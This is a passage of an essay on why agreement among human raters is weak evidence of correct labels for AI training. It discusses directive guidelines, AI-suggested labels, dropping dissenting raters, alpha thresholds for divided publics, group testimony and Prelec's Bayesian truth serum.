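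Raters who follow the same guide will agree more if it tells them to prefer cautious answers, whether or not caution is right. The developer wants this agreement if the raters' job is to apply its rules, but if their job is to provide evidence about what is harmful, part of the agreement only reflects the instructions they were given.

The TikTok study shows how hard it can be to tell a clearer question from a more directive one. When ten people answered a single question about whether a comment was anti-immigrant, agreement, measured by alpha, was only 0.175. The researchers then split the task into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively, and alpha in the next pilot was 0.49. They had also recruited new raters and dropped two of them, so the wording may not explain the whole improvement. The second question listed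 "deportation rhetoric" as a form of negative portrayal. This probably reduced confusion, but it also required raters to count such rhetoric as negative even if they thought a call for deportations could be ordinary criticism of policy.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) ran an experiment in which 410 raters assigned themes such as vaccine hesitancy or housing to excerpts from community conversations. Some raters worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by an AI model. Five people judged each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

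The AI suggestions didn't make raters faster, but they did make them more confident. Raters adopted so many of the suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed significantly. AI models scored significantly higher when graded against these labels than against labels from unaided raters. The raters' failure rate on simple checks of understanding did not change significantly, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from those checks. If five raters see the same suggestion before choosing, their agreement may reflect one AI model's answer and their willingness to accept it. The same thing can happen without the developer's knowledge if raters privately consult the same chatbot.

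### Filtering raters by agreement

A developer can also raise agreement by removing the raters who disagree with the majority, but this doesn't make the remaining raters better judges. If seven of ten raters always prefer private talks and three always prefer telling the parents, a randomly chosen pair agrees 53 per cent of the time. If the developer drops the three, every pair agrees.

Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, used a procedure of this kind. They asked crowd workers how long the author of a tweet would stay in the city it was sent from. For each batch, they did the following:

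1. They estimated each worker's competence with a program that, like Dawid and Skene's method, infers it from the ratings themselves.
2. They discarded all the ratings by the worker with the lowest score.
3. They recalculated alpha, and repeated the process until it reached at least 0.6.

The final average alpha was 0.68. This is weak evidence that the remaining workers were right, because the procedure continued until alpha was high.

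The researchers also had six AI models label the tweets, and kept the four that agreed best with the others. The combined human label and the combined AI label matched on only about 36 per cent of tweets, less than the 46 per cent or so expected by chance given how often each side used each label. Both groups had passed a test of agreement, yet on most tweets at least one of them must have been wrong.

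In the TikTok study, the researchers recruited eight people and dropped two after a qualification test. One failed an attention check. The second passed the attention checks but had an average kappa of only 0.13 with the other raters on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. This rater may have misunderstood the question, answered carelessly while still noticing the checks, or had a different idea of what counts as hostile. The researchers kept another rater who stood out, one who called 34 to 37 per cent of comments anti-immigrant, while the others did so for 16 to 29 per cent.

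Developers have good reason to filter ratings. Yu and colleagues discarded about 30 per cent of the ratings they collected because workers had failed basic checks or appeared to click at random. Someone who clicks at random will have a kappa near 0 with everybody, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of low agreement. How long someone stayed in a city is also a matter of fact, so if two people disagree about it, at least one is wrong. Careless ratings don't represent anyone's point of view, so a developer gains no diversity of views by keeping them.

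The TikTok researchers also compared their workers with a specialist, whose average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, compared with 0.47 among the workers themselves. They take this to justify using majority labels. The specialist's agreement with the workers is better evidence than the workers' agreement with each other, because nobody had selected the specialist for agreeing with them. But the specialist answered the same two questions as the workers, so any mistake built into the questions would affect both.

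A developer can remove careless raters without removing dissenters by measuring agreement only on clear-cut items. Someone who clicks at random has less than one chance in 1,000 of matching the majority on at least 24 of 30 clear-cut yes-or-no items. A careful rater with unusual views about immigration should still pass, because nearly everyone agrees on the clear-cut items. Repeating some contested items would help too, since a dissenter will tend to give the same unpopular answer again. The tenth rater, who saw a possible step towards harassment in the manager's message, would probably pass both tests, but a filter based on all items might remove her.

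### When disagreement is the finding

When a developer wants to know what a population values, raters who disagree may all be reporting their own values accurately. Coyne thinks agreement rates suit questions of fact and the extension role, where raters are all trying to find the same answer. He considers them "clearly out of place" when raters represent a population's preferences or exercise authority, because nobody should expect a divided public to agree.

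A threshold for alpha would in fact reject a perfect survey. Suppose a developer recruits a random sample of the public, everyone honestly picks the answer they prefer, and a share p of the public prefers the more popular answer in each pair. If the developer shuffles the positions of the answers, then on average:

alpha = (2p − 1)²

When the public is divided 70 to 30, alpha is only 0.16. It reaches 0.6 only when the division is about 89 to 11. A developer that insisted on 0.6 would have to drop questions on which people disagree or raters who disagree with the majority, and either would give it a false picture of the public.

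As with gold questions, Coyne's objection doesn't apply if the developer asks raters to predict what most people prefer, because the raters are then all estimating the same fact.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how researchers collect and combine ratings, and criticises the field for treating disagreement as noise. It cites evidence that people are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group, and that men's judgments of which streets are safe miss risks that women perceive. It also argues that poorly paid raters give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing money. If so, penalising disagreement makes a high agreement rate less informative, because raters who fear for their pay will try to guess what the others will say.

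The review makes a strong case that some disagreement carries information, but it doesn't measure how much. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) warn that majority voting can throw out the views of the people who know most, even on questions of fact. But they want developers to preserve only disagreement that is relevant to the task, and like Sliwa, they don't think that a person's background guarantees insight. They suggest that people exchange their reasons as well as their verdicts, which would help a developer judge relevance. For example, the developer could distinguish a rater who picked A because the brother has a gambling problem from one who picked it by accident.

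### Whether a majority label is a group's testimony

When seven of ten raters pick B, a developer may record that "the raters" prefer B, as if the group had given a single answer. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a group to testify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, summativists think a group's testimony consists of the testimony of some or all of its members. Non-summativists think a group can testify to something no member has said. Their example is a United Nations Population Commission report on population changes in North, Central and South America. Different members had researched each region, and none of them believed the combined claim until they read the report.

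On a summative view, a majority label can be the raters' testimony, since most of them chose B. On a non-summative view, it is harder to say who is testifying. Unlike the Commission, which had a mandate and issued a report in its own name, the raters may not know that the others exist, and nobody has authorised the developer to speak for them. Miranda Fricker's account of group testimony would also require a joint assurance that the developer could rely on, and the raters give none.

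The developer may even record something that every rater would deny. Suppose it follows Coyne's advice to split a rating into separate questions, and asks three raters whether an answer is accurate, whether it is kind and whether it is safe. One rater says it is inaccurate, another that it is unkind, and the third that it is unsafe, but each rates it well on the other two questions. By a majority of two to one on each question, the developer records the answer as accurate, kind and safe, though no rater thinks it is all three.

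A majority label is more accurately described as a conclusion the developer draws from several people's testimony than as testimony from the group. The developer chose the rule for combining the ratings and has to defend it. A panel that met, discussed the brother case and approved a joint statement would come much closer to testifying as a group, though its members would no longer be independent.

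### Rewarding honesty without an answer key

Paying raters for agreement encourages them to guess the majority's view. Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed an alternative in 2004, known as the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The person's score depends partly on how accurate the predictions are, and partly on whether their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

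score for an answer = ln(actual share / typical predicted share)

Suppose 30 per cent of raters pick A, but raters typically predicted that 20 per cent would. Those who picked A score ln(0.3 / 0.2), or about 0.41. The other 70 per cent picked B, and raters typically predicted 80 per cent, so those who picked B score ln(0.7 / 0.8), or about −0.13. The minority scores higher because its view is more common than raters predicted.

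Scoring answers by how much more common they are than people predicted can reward honesty, because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers A will usually expect A to be more popular than people who prefer B expect it to be. They should therefore expect others to underestimate A's popularity, and expect to score best by choosing A. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large enough, and people draw the same kind of conclusions from their own opinions.

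Those conditions limit the method's usefulness to a developer. Raters who coordinate could earn high scores without being honest, and raters who don't understand the scoring may not respond to it. The method also doubles the number of questions. Most importantly, it rewards sincerity rather than competence, so a rater who believes that a dangerous dose is safe has an incentive to say so under Prelec's scheme. The method is thus best suited to questions about what raters prefer or believe, where the developer mostly needs sincerity.

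Prelec and two colleagues later adapted the idea to questions of fact by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg often know that others get it wrong, so the correct answer is chosen more often than predicted, even if most people choose the wrong one. The same could be true of a common mistake about medicines. In the brother case, a surprisingly popular answer might just be the view of people who know they are in a minority.

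### Agreement and the four tests

Suppose ten raters agree that a dose is safe, and another ten agree that one piece of advice is better than another. Their agreement is a reason to believe them if they judged independently and each is better than chance. It suggests that they are reliable rather than guessing, but it doesn't help distinguish reliable raters from raters who share a mistake, since both would agree.

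The requirement that reasons rest on something other than testimony is harder to meet. A developer can observe the agreement for itself, but if it checks raters only against other raters, its reasoning is circular. Shogenji tries to avoid this circularity by treating reliability as a hypothesis. The developer can avoid it for doses by testing raters on gold questions from a reference work, which gives it an independent reason to think that each rater is better than chance, but it may have only the designers' own opinions to test them against on the moral part of the brother case.

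Agreement does well on the third test, whether the evidence concerns the right kind of judgment, because a developer can measure agreement on the contested items themselves. Gold questions can't be used for those items. The developer should report agreement on contested items separately, since a project's overall alpha may mostly reflect agreement on the easy ones.

High agreement shows that most raters are not clicking at random. But they may have agreed because they followed the same misleading instruction, because they accepted the same AI suggestion, or because the developer removed those who disagreed. The developer can reduce these doubts by recording raters' choices before they see any suggestion and by publishing the agreement rates from before and after it removed anyone.
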